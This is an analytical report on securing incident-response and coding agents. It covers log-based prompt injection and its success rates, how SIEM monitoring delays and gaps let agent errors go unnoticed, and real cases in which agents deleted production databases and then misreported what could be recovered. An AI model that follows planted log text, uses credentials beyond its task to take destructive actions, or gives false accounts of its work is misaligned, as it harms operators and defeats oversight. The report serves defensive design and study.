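Written summaries may be particularly easy to distort. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) asked a model to classify security logs, summarise them or recommend a response. With no defence in place, text that imitated the end of a log entry and then added a reassuring verdict distorted 96 per cent of summaries. The model usually left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, rather than explicitly calling it harmless, so a monitor that checked only for a wrong verdict would have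 missed nearly all of these failures. The experiment used synthetic logs and one small, older model, GPT-4o mini, so the 96 per cent figure is weak evidence about current models.

An agent that treats old log entries as instructions can also do damage without an attacker. Some of Shah's harmless test records described completed repairs. Across all the harmless records, Llama ran a command that Shah classed as dangerous in 44 per cent of trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18 per cent.

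### Hostile text from trusted colleagues

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, employees shared the working malicious prompt in Slack from their own accounts, meaning no harm, and any internal agent that read the thread would have read the prompt too. This is a counterexample to Clinton's reasoning that only a malicious insider or a hijacked account could inject instructions through Slack.

The marker added to the thread, called a canary string, could reveal that an agent had read the prompt but couldn't stop the agent from following it. Anthropic doesn't say whether any agent read the prompt.

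Employees often paste outside text into chat, such as a customer's complaint or an error they want help with. Monitoring alerts can also include outside text when they quote a failed request. Slack shows a trusted sender for each of these messages, but an agent can't tell from the sender's name who wrote the quoted part.

The incident agent could do the same. If it accepted a false diagnosis from the logs and posted it, an outsider's text would become an internal message from a company agent, and the coding agent might act on it. Anthropic warns in general terms that a system may trust one agent's output more than raw tool results because it came from "us". Nobody has reported such an attack through Anthropic's incident agent, but each step resembles something that has happened in an experiment or in Anthropic's own use.

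### What a low success rate means

Current models resist ordinary injections much better than those of a year ago, but like Opus 4.7 they still do worse when an attacker can keep trying. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.2 per cent on one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 for Opus 5, which was released in July 2026. On the same test, the rate within 15 attempts was 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

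The incident agent moved to a much weaker model in November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt and 63 per cent within 100 attempts.

Even 0.2 per cent can add up. If each planted entry has probability p of misleading the agent, and the entries are independent, the chance that at least one of n entries succeeds is

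1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.2 per cent, the 29 records that Pasquini's software planted on the social network would have a 5.6 per cent chance of misleading an agent that read them all. If the attacker repeated this every night for a month, the agent would read 870 planted records, and the chance would rise to about 82 per cent. Only the planted records count as attempts, even if the agent reads thousands of entries in one incident. Planting them takes an attacker almost no effort, since the application does the logging.

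The formula is a useful warning, but it forecasts poorly because attempts aren't independent. The table compares the published percentage rates for repeated attempts with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The tests differed between models, so the rows can't be used to rank them.

| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
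| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 63 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1 | 100 | 5 to 6 | 9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 15 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Rounding could explain the gap for Opus 4.7, but not the one for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. The likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing one of the hard ones. Shah found the same unevenness in logs, where GPT-4o resisted one planted text in all five trials and followed another in all five.

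An attacker's text that works on the agent tonight will probably work at the next incident too, though ten thousand copies of a text that doesn't work may be no more dangerous than one. The attacker can also rehearse against the same commercial model beforehand, rather than finding a working text by trial and error on the company's systems. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly object to relying on the model as a security barrier, because if it refuses 99 per cent of the time, attackers can look for the remaining 1 per cent.

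The rate also depends on where the model is working. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the news site VentureBeat reports that a single attempt by an adaptive attacker succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time in programming tasks, or 2.09 per cent with extra safeguards. These figures cannot replace a test on production logs, especially as Pasquini's false diagnoses succeeded where ordinary injections failed.

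### Filtering the fields

Shah found that general-purpose filters did badly on attacks planted in logs. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text outside a log. The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) recommends treating log text as data and keeping it apart from instructions. Pandey and Bhujang tried a simple version of this by labelling each field as untrusted, and the average success rate of their attacks fell from 26.6 to 17.3 per cent. A label can't help much if the model still accepts the text as true. When they limited the model to a few fixed answers as well, the rate fell to 11.8 per cent.

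Pasquini and colleagues had more success by removing the text. Their defence first finds every field that outsiders can fill, then replaces each value in those fields with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent reads the entry. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors. Engineers keep the original logs. With this filter, none of the attacks succeeded, and the researchers report no practical loss in the agents' ability to diagnose faults.

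The defence fails if the company misses a field or if an entry has no regular structure for the software to match. It also hides the cause of a fault when that cause is a customer's input, a drawback that may not show up in a benchmark. If an unusual character in an address crashes the checkout, for example, an agent that sees only a label would have to ask an engineer to look at the original.

### When the agent can do little with what it reads

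Clinton could accept all of this and still defend the approval. Shah points out that, whatever the logs contain, an agent that can only read them can't give an attacker more access or run an attacker's program. Even if a planted entry took over Anthropic's agent completely, the agent could only post messages and write documents.

I think this is a better argument for the approval than "none", because it holds even if an injection succeeds. But it doesn't cover the agent's advice to engineers. An engineer who has just woken up may carry out a harmful fix that the agent couldn't make itself, especially if the agent has added accurate details to a false diagnosis. Answering "none" also makes it easier to skip precautions. Under Clinton's guide, companies that give that answer should move quickly, so they may never filter the logs or warn the engineers.

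A company can use a test copy of its systems to find where outsiders can put text in front of its agent. It sends a unique marker through every public form, address and request header, then searches for that marker in everything the agent can read, including Slack, where alerts may carry it. Pasquini's method for finding the fields uses this technique, as did Anthropic's staff in Slack. Wherever the marker turns up, an outsider can put text for the agent to read. If it turns up nowhere, the company can reasonably conclude that no such place exists, provided that the markers covered every route and that employees don't paste outside text into the channels the agent reads.

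If the marker appears, the company can plant false diagnoses in those fields and count how often the agent repeats them in its advice and how often it acts on them. The test needs many trials because a result of zero can still miss a low rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's zero in Shah's main test came from 160 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3 per cent. The company would need to repeat the test after changing the model or adding a log field, since either could change the result.

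## Does an audit trail limit damage or only explain it?

If a planted log entry misleads the agent, or the agent misreads a genuine one, the company depends on somebody noticing what the agent does next. Clinton expects anything unexpected from Anthropic's incident agent to surface in "minutes, not weeks", because every action reaches the SIEM. But an audit trail limits damage only if a person or a program reads it and stops the agent while there is still harm to prevent. After that, it can only help staff explain and repair what happened, as it did when Anthropic's staff worked out why the agent had asked for a code fix.

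### From a wrong restart to a disabled account

Suppose an online shop that runs on AWS lets the AI agent that handles outages restart any server. At 2:20 a.m. the agent misreads an error and begins restarting healthy servers one after another.

CloudTrail, the AWS service that records activity in a customer's account, logs each restart, but the shop can't use the log entry until CloudTrail delivers it. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes, which AWS doesn't guarantee.

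Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured how long CloudTrail entries took to arrive in the accounts of his own company, Tracebit, which sells intrusion detection. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99 per cent arrived within just over five. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox found nothing unusual about the entries that came hours late. Where Tracebit had very little activity, nearly every entry took exactly five minutes. Cox suggests that CloudTrail starts a five-minute timer when an entry arrives, then sends it together with any others that follow in that time. If he is right, a company whose systems are quiet at night will usually wait the full five minutes for entries from those hours.

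The SIEM then has to fetch the entry, convert it to a standard format and store it. Panther, a SIEM, typically takes around 10 minutes to process records from GitHub, according to its page *Why are my GitHub Audit logs showing a latency of 10-15 minutes*. A customer who asked Panther about CloudTrail in 2024 reported about 15 minutes between an event and its alert.

Next, a rule has to match the entry. In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, ordinary scheduled rules wait five minutes so that late entries can arrive. This wait partly overlaps with the delivery delay. Near-real-time rules run every minute with a two-minute delay, but each customer can have only 50. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* now recommends custom detections, a newer type of rule without that limit.

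A single restart is normal during an outage, so the shop needs a rule that detects several restarts of healthy servers within a few minutes. Rules that combine events this way are among the slower kinds. In Google's SIEM, they normally run every 10 minutes or every hour, according to Google Cloud's *Understand rule detection delays*.

An alert rule may also miss a late entry. Microsoft describes a rule that runs every five minutes and searches the last five minutes. If an entry arrives two minutes after the event, it may be too late for one search and too old for the next, so no alert fires. Microsoft suggests searching the last seven minutes instead and using each entry's arrival time to avoid duplicate alerts. The longer search would still miss an entry that arrived 16 hours late, like the slowest one in Cox's data.

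Once an alert fires, the on-call engineer has to see it, decide that the restarts are wrong, disable the account and cancel its live tokens. How long this takes depends on the company, and during an outage the engineer already has many alerts to read. The table adds up the shop's delays, using hypothetical figures.

| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| CloudTrail records and delivers the entry | 5 |
| The SIEM processes it | 5 |
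| A rule matches it and raises an alert | 5 |
| The engineer decides that the agent is at fault | 7 |
| The engineer disables the account and cancels its tokens | 3 |
| Total | 25 |

Nobody could know that something is wrong during the first 15 of the 25 minutes, so a faster engineer can't shorten that delay. A faster SIEM can't shorten the remaining 10 minutes.

### Calculating the loss before the stop

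The total in the table is the time to stop, T. If the agent takes at most r harmful actions per minute, and each does at most h dollars of harm, then

harmful actions before the stop = r × T

loss ≤ r × T × h

The number of actions can't be less than one, because the clock starts with the first of them.

Suppose the agent posts log extracts with customer addresses to a company-wide channel instead of restarting anything. It starts at 2:31 a.m. and posts two messages a minute, each doing up to $40 of harm. If T is 25 minutes, it posts 50 messages and the loss is at most $2,000. Cutting T to 10 minutes reduces that to 20 messages and at most $800. If no rule matches and a colleague notices only at 9:00, T is 389 minutes and the agent posts 778 messages.

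The company could also limit the agent to one message every two minutes. The table compares the largest possible loss with and without this cap.

| | Stopped after 10 minutes | Stopped after 25 minutes | Noticed at 9:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages a minute | $800 | $2,000 | $31,120 |
| One message every two minutes | $200 | $500 | $7,780 |

The cap reduces the loss by three quarters in every column. Unlike a faster alert, it works even when nobody is watching, and it saves the most money when detection fails. It interferes little with normal work, since an incident agent rarely has something new to report more than once every two minutes.

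How a company words the cap matters, however. A cap of 30 messages an hour is looser than a cap of one every two minutes, because it lets the agent post all 30 in the first 15 minutes. If the counter resets on the hour and the agent starts at 2:50, it can post 20 messages before 3:00 and 30 more by 3:15. Without a cap, it would have posted the same 50 messages in those 25 minutes.

An expiring credential limits T, just as a cap limits r. If the agent's access ends after an hour unless an engineer renews it, the agent can post at most 120 messages before 3:31, even if every alert fails. Automatic renewal would remove this limit, because a malfunctioning agent would keep its access.

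The formula gives an upper limit, which may be far above the real loss because, for example, fifty copies of the same extract do little more harm than one. Stopping the agent doesn't remove what it has already posted, so h has to include the harm from messages that colleagues can read until someone deletes them.

Now suppose the agent can delete the customer database with one call, the shop has no backup, and rebuilding the database would cost $500,000. The loss is $500,000 whether the engineer disables the account after one minute or 25, because an agent can finish a deletion in seconds. In one real case, it took nine seconds. A cap of one deletion a day would still allow this loss, and a shorter T could at most save a second database.

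The same is true of a secret that leaves the company. The company has to prevent actions like these or find a way to reverse them, because detection can't limit the loss from the first one.

### Four claims about a log entry

When a company reports that an agent's actions reach its SIEM, it may be making any of four claims:

- The company has a record of the action.
- The record identifies the agent as the one that acted.
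- A rule would recognise the action as wrong.
- A person or program could then stop the agent.

The 25-minute figure assumes that all four are true. If one is false, T lasts until somebody notices the damage some other way. Clinton makes the first claim about Anthropic's incident agent, and his question on observability also covers the second. He doesn't describe the rules for recognising a bad post or say who would get the alert at night.

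### Actions that leave no record

A service's audit log may not cover everything, though companies often assume it does. AWS distinguishes management events, which concern a resource such as a server, from data events, which concern what is inside it. Data events include deleting a stored file or a database item. AWS's *Logging data events* explains that CloudTrail doesn't record data events by default and charges extra for them. With the default settings, CloudTrail would therefore record an agent deleting a whole database table, but not an agent emptying the same table item by item.

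Slack matters more for an agent like Anthropic's, which changes things mainly by posting messages. Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API* describes a log, available only on the Enterprise plan, that covers some of an organisation's events and doesn't include what people write. *Audit Logs API methods & actions* has entries for creating and joining a channel, and another for messages that an AI app sends on a user's behalf through Slack's MCP server, a standard connection between AI systems and other software. The categories for channels and apps have no entry for an ordinary message. The shop's SIEM might therefore record that the agent opened an incident channel but not the customer addresses it posted there.

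A company has to get the text another way. Slack suggests a product for legal searches or preventing data loss. Slack's *Using the Admin Oversight API* describes a near-real-time alternative, which organisations have to request and which is limited to 100 messages an hour. That would be enough for one agent under a strict cap but not for a busy company. The simplest method is to have the software that runs the agent's tools save each message as it sends it. Anthropic may do this, but Clinton doesn't explain where the SIEM's entries come from.

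Google's records of documents are fuller but have gaps too. According to Google's *Drive log events*, an organisation gets entries when users create, edit or delete files, but not when they print a Google Doc or email a Drive file as a Gmail attachment. Google's *Data retention and lag times* says that entries about Drive files arrive within a couple of minutes, while entries about access tokens take a couple of hours. A company could therefore learn that an agent had created a document long before it learned that an app had gained new access. Google warns that some entries take longer, and that in rare cases an event may never appear.

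| Service | Documented delay | What the record can lack |
|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | About 5 minutes on average | Changes to stored files and database items, by default |
| Google Drive | A couple of minutes | Printed Google Docs, files attached in Gmail |
| Google access tokens | A couple of hours | Rare events that never appear |
| Slack audit logs | None given | The text of messages |
| Microsoft Sentinel | 2 or 5 minutes, on top of any delay at the source | Anything the source didn't record or send |

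On 17 July 2026, Clinton wrote that activity in Claude Cowork didn't appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs or in its Compliance API, which customers use to collect compliance records. Customers could still get a record by connecting a separate stream to their SIEM. The stream includes every tool call, with its parameters, duration, user and session, and whether it succeeded. But a company that relied on the formal logs alone would have had no record from Anthropic of what Cowork did. The stream also includes users' prompts by default, so turning it on may send confidential material to the company's SIEM.

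Isolating an agent can also hide its actions. Anthropic ran the first version of Cowork inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept Claude away from the rest of the user's files. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Anthropic found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so security teams could see only that the machine was running. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

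A service-account agent on a company's own servers can have the same problem, because the sandbox that limits its reach may also shut out the company's monitoring software. The company can deal with this by recording outgoing requests at the proxy or gateway they have to pass through.

### Finding the agent in the record

A separate service account makes it much easier to tell an agent's actions from an employee's, but only if the company's log searches use the right fields. When an app triggers an event, Slack adds the app's name and permissions to the audit log entry. Drive entries can include the app's ID and a field that is true when an app acted on a user's behalf under organisation-wide authority. A search that reads only the email address in such an entry would attribute the action to the employee.

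Audit logs don't always identify who caused an event, and Slack's occasionally records a placeholder instead. Anthropic had a similar problem after the Cowork flaw in which Claude uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account. Anthropic's servers couldn't tell whether a request came from Cowork's virtual machine or from another program using the same service, so Anthropic had to put the new check inside the virtual machine.

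Recording which account acted may also not be enough. When Anthropic's incident agent asked the coding agent for a fix, the coding agent uploaded the change. An accurate record of that upload would name the coding agent but not the agent that prompted it. Staff could connect the two because the Slack message and the incident agent's reasoning had both survived. To connect them reliably, a company needs an identifier that is passed along with a request from one agent to the next.

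### Recognising a permitted action as wrong

Even a complete record of who did what doesn't show whether an action was a mistake. Slack flags some unusual behaviour but states that its audit log can't determine whether an action was appropriate. Anthropic makes the same point about an agent that reads a malicious tool result and then sends data to an attacker. The log contains "a successful, authorized API call", and Anthropic sees no signal in it to find afterwards. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this slows the agent down and doesn't catch everything.

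Bad advice from an incident agent is even harder to detect with a rule. If the agent tells engineers to add servers when the real cause is a lost cache, every field in the record is normal, because the agent posted an ordinary message in the right channel during a real incident. The error is in the message's text, and only someone who understands the outage could correct it.

SIEMs also miss a lot of conventional attacks. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports a 2025 study by the security company CardinalOps, which compared companies' SIEM rules with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. On average, a company had rules for 21 per cent of the methods, and for only four of the ten that attackers used most. Thirteen per cent of rules could never raise an alert, because of problems such as a misconfigured data source or a missing field.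 According to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025), the study covered more than 13,000 rules from hundreds of SIEMs in active use. Those SIEMs already collected enough information to cover over 90 per cent of the methods, so they mainly lacked working rules, not logs.

CardinalOps sells tools for improving SIEM rules, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The academic paper *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023) reports a different weakness: attackers could evade 129 of 292 widely available SIEM rules. Neither figure measures how likely a company is to catch its agent making a mistake. ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do, and an agent that gives bad advice or restarts the wrong server may not be doing anything on the list.

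It is easier to write rules for a service-account agent than for an employee because the agent has a single job. Nobody can list everything an employee might legitimately do, but three short rules would cover the outage agent: it should post only in incident channels, post only while an incident is open, and never try to delete anything. These rules would also catch the agent using its permissions in a new way, even if nobody had predicted it.

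If the company can state a rule that precisely, though, it can often have a gateway refuse the action instead of raising an alert, which reduces T to zero for the actions the rule covers. Alerts are more useful for behaviour that is only suspicious, such as an agent searching ten times as many logs as usual, because refusing it would often be wrong.

A rule can also fail without anyone knowing, as the 13 per cent of rules in the CardinalOps study did. The company can check by having the agent's account post a fake customer address in the wrong channel, then timing how long the alert takes to appear and how long the engineer takes to respond. This measures T directly and reveals a missing log field or a broken rule before a real address is posted there. Google's and Cox's figures suggest repeating the test, because the slowest deliveries are rare and one quick result could be luck.

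### Who can stop the agent at night

An alert is of little use if the person who gets it can't disable the account. Clinton advises companies to prepare several ways of stopping an agent. In Claude Cowork, one switch disconnects every user from outside systems, even in sessions already running. Administrators can also remove one group's access or block writes through one connection. The narrower options make a quick stop more likely, because an engineer who can only turn off everything will want to be sure there's a problem first.

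The company could also let the SIEM disable the account as soon as a rule matches. In the shop's case this would remove the ten minutes that the engineer needs, so T would fall from 25 minutes to 15, and the agent would post 30 messages instead of 50. But a false alarm would then disable the agent in the middle of an outage. This would do little harm if the agent only investigates and posts, since the engineer can carry on without it. Suddenly stopping an agent that is halfway through moving traffic between servers could make the outage worse, so that kind of agent also needs a safe point at which to stop.

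Even with an automatic stop, the shop still has to wait the 15 minutes it takes to deliver, process and match the log entries. Only a check that the action must pass before it takes effect can avoid that delay.

### The fields a record needs

To support both a quick stop and a later explanation, each record should contain at least:

- **Times:** when the action finished and when the SIEM received the record. The difference is the delay, which the company needs to know in order to set its rules' search periods.
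- **Agent:** the service account, plus the versions of the model and its instructions. Without these, staff couldn't tell that a change in behaviour began with a model upgrade.
- **Origin:** the incident, person or other agent that prompted the action, with an identifier that follows the request between agents.
- **Action and target:** the tool, the exact arguments and the resource. For a message, this includes the channel and the text, or a protected copy of it.
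- **Authority:** the permission or rule that allowed the action, and the name of anyone who approved it.
- **Result:** whether the action succeeded, what it changed and what was there before.

The services supply some of these fields. AWS records times in a single time zone and includes response details when an action creates, changes or deletes something. Slack sometimes includes the previous value of a setting. The Cowork stream, as Clinton describes it, covers the tool, its arguments and the result, but he doesn't mention the model's version or the earlier contents of anything the agent changed. A company would have to add the missing fields in its own software.

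If an audit log records only that an agent changed a server's memory limit to 2 gigabytes, an engineer can't tell from it what to change the limit back to. The previous value is easy to overlook because it doesn't help anyone detect a mistake.

The model's reasoning usefully supplements the record of what the agent did, as Anthropic's November episode showed, but doesn't replace it. Staff also need a copy of that record that the agent can't alter and that is kept long enough. AWS lets customers verify that nobody has changed a log file since delivery. Google keeps most log entries for six months, so a company that discovers a problem later will need its own copy.

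### Problems that took months to find

Ponemon's figure of 67 days to contain an insider incident doesn't predict how long a company would take to contain an incident agent. Clinton thinks the comparison is apt because an agent that departs from its owner's intentions looks just like an insider attack. But an employee's misuse is spread among thousands of ordinary actions, and the company may need to investigate before it can act against her, whereas an incident agent has one job and an engineer can disable it without an investigation. The figure does show that incidents can last for months even in organisations that have spent years on programmes to prevent them.

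Anthropic's 2026 security tests, in which Claude models reached real systems, are a closer comparison because they involved AI agents and Anthropic had the transcripts throughout. The tests were supposed to be isolated, whereas a company running an operations agent expects it to affect real systems and sets alerts for that. Still, the first incident happened in April, and Anthropic didn't recognise it until it went back through the transcripts about three months later.

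OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. A company that gives an agent a service account usually runs the systems the agent can change, or at least has an administrator's view of them, so it can compare the agent's record with the records in those systems. OpenAI didn't run the portal and had no administrator's view of it. The case therefore applies more to agents with open internet access than to an incident agent with no outside connections.

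None of these cases measures how quickly a SIEM alert stops a service-account agent. Clinton's "minutes" is plausible if somebody foresaw the outcome and wrote a working rule for it. An outcome that nobody foresaw may go undiscovered until someone reads the records unprompted.

That makes quiet faults the most dangerous for an agent with narrow permissions. Two leaked addresses a minute will attract attention even without a rule, but a slightly wrong diagnosis once or twice a week may not. The company can look for these by having an engineer read the full record of one incident in ten, chosen at random. If the agent makes the same mistake in every incident and the engineer always recognises it, the chance of finding it within n incidents is

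1 − 0.9^n

The chance of finding the mistake passes 50 per cent after 7 incidents and 90 per cent after 22, which would take 11 weeks at two incidents a week. If the engineer read every record, they would find the mistake in the first incident but spend much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

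## Can approval steps and undo windows make write access acceptable?

An agent can delete a database with one call, too quickly for faster alerts to help. A company can have someone approve the call first or make the deletion reversible. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had neither safeguard on 24 April 2026, when a programming agent deleted its production database in nine seconds.

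### Nine seconds at PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how a routine task went wrong. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for tests, when it found a credential that didn't match. To fix the mismatch, it set out to delete a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

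The agent needed a token to do so, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command through Railway's API (the interface programs use to give it instructions), and Railway carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume turned out to hold both the production database and the backups that PocketOS had made through Railway. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old.

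On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

In Railway's own write-up, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the token and the call but disagrees about the tokens Railway offers. Crane calls every one of them "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that work only in one workspace, project or environment, and says the token in this incident covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

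Both may be right. The narrower tokens are limited in where they work, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that could change domains without also being able to delete volumes, apart from permissions that users grant to outside apps. So a token for the production site's domains might have been able to delete the production database even if Crane had limited it to one project.

They also disagree about backups. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster, and the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway recovered the database and that Crane confirmed the recovery.

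Another Railway customer, whose volume had disappeared eleven days before PocketOS's, asked for help in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions in the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended that period to API deletions (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

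### The confession and the missing control

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. This is weak evidence of the cause, though Crane presents it as a confession, because a language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation that may not match what led to the command. The rule the agent quoted as one it had broken was about destructive git commands, which change a code repository, and deleting a Railway volume isn't one.

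The command, the token's permissions and the effect are much better documented, and they are enough to identify the missing control. With a token that could not delete volumes, the call would have failed, whatever the agent believed about staging. If Railway offered no such token, PocketOS could have got the same protection by keeping the existing token out of any file the agent could read.

A 48-hour delay would have let the call through but prevented most of the harm, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. An approval prompt would have been less certain to work, because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, which a person would have had to look up to learn that the volume was in production.

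### Other deletions

During a code freeze in July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible", NDTV reports.

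Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still reach the live data. Replit responded by separating the development and live databases. The agent's sessions now connect to the development database, according to Replit's documentation.

The agent's statements were unreliable in this case too. The newsletter The Weekly Swarm reports that the agent told Lemkin that rolling back the deletion wouldn't work, but that he recovered the data anyway. An engineer who believed such a statement might give up on data that a backup could restore.

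The cause of a 13-hour outage at Amazon in December 2025 is disputed. Reuters cites a Financial Times report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI programming tool, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon attributes the outage to a misconfigured role and says it affected one cost-tracking service for customers in one of 39 regions. Amazon told The Stack that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action.

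These accounts are compatible. The role made the deletion possible, but either Kiro or the engineer still had to choose it. Amazon is right that any tool with the same permissions could have caused the problem, but that doesn't show that an engineer working by hand would have deleted the environment. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

The loss on 28 July 2026 would have been harder to prevent with an approval step. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer had given Claude Opus 5 access to a personal project's production database so that it could repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing such changes, to compare two versions of the structure. To make the comparison, Prisma rebuilt one version in a disposable "shadow" database, which it first emptied without a confirmation prompt. The agent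 had given Prisma the production database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the production database.

Prisma reset all 22 tables. Two disappeared because the old files it used for the rebuild didn't include them, as Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

A person asked to approve that command would have seen `prisma migrate diff`, which looks like a harmless comparison, but the address that followed made it dangerous. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames such losses on tools more than on agents. When some database tools block a command, their error message names the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to run the command may use it.

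Madden works for Prisma and is promoting version 8, which has neither a shadow database nor a command to reset everything. He also concedes that no tool can stop an agent that holds the database credentials. But removing the dangerous step protects hurried engineers as well as agents, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading a warning.

These cases don't show how often agents destroy data. The largest collection comes from Cyera, which sells data-security products. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand. They count 188 cases in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. Deletion is the most common type of damage they list, with 65 incidents.

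The article's main categories add up to 218, which matches neither the 188 nor the broader total of 344 cases. Some of the examples involve one person's computer or cryptocurrency account, not a company's systems. About a month after Railway and Crane said PocketOS's data had been restored, the article said some of it was permanently lost. Public reports overrepresent spectacular failures, and nobody knows how many agents ran without one, so the collection can't provide a failure rate, though it does show that deletions happen in practice.

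### What a 93 per cent approval rate shows

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) updates the 93 per cent approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts to 97 per cent. Neither rate shows by itself that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97 per cent of commands if 97 of every 100 were harmless. The measure that matters is the share of dangerous commands that reviewers reject.

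Anthropic measured that share with 1,053 paid testers working on programming tasks. At one point in each session, the prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's automatic check, given the same commands, blocked 89 per cent.

Adding a person behind the automatic check would have achieved little in this experiment, because the testers rejected only six of the 116 commands the check missed.

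The testers weren't working on their own systems, and an engineer protecting a database her company depends on might read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why most users would now get automatic approval by default. Even so, testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which supports the view that repeated prompts make people less attentive.

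People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may be about the approach rather than danger, but they suggest that users read plans. But approving a plan doesn't stop the agent from departing from it. A plan for PocketOS's staging task would almost certainly not have mentioned deleting the production database.

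Asking for approval less often also saves attention. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets the agent read files and write inside its project folder but blocks network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84 per cent. Anthropic doesn't report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the reduction is still worthwhile because the sandbox limits the damage either way.

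Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or disabled its prompts for shell commands.

Approval may work better for an outage agent than for a programming agent, because the team can reserve it for a few actions. If the agent needs to restart a service twice a month, the engineer will see two requests a month rather than dozens a day. She will be tired when they arrive, though, so each request has to include the facts she needs to decide. "Delete the production database, last separate backup three months ago" would probably make her stop, while "Delete volume 3d2c42fb" is almost useless. A program should look up those facts, because an agent that mistakes production for staging will repeat the mistake in its request.

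### Approval by a second model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier. It checks nearly everything else in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case and decides again.

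| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage makes the system much less annoying but lets more overeager actions through. Anthropic measured blocked actions on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, but it had only 52 real overeager actions to test for misses. With a sample that small, a 17 per cent miss rate is consistent with a true rate of about 9 to 30 per cent.

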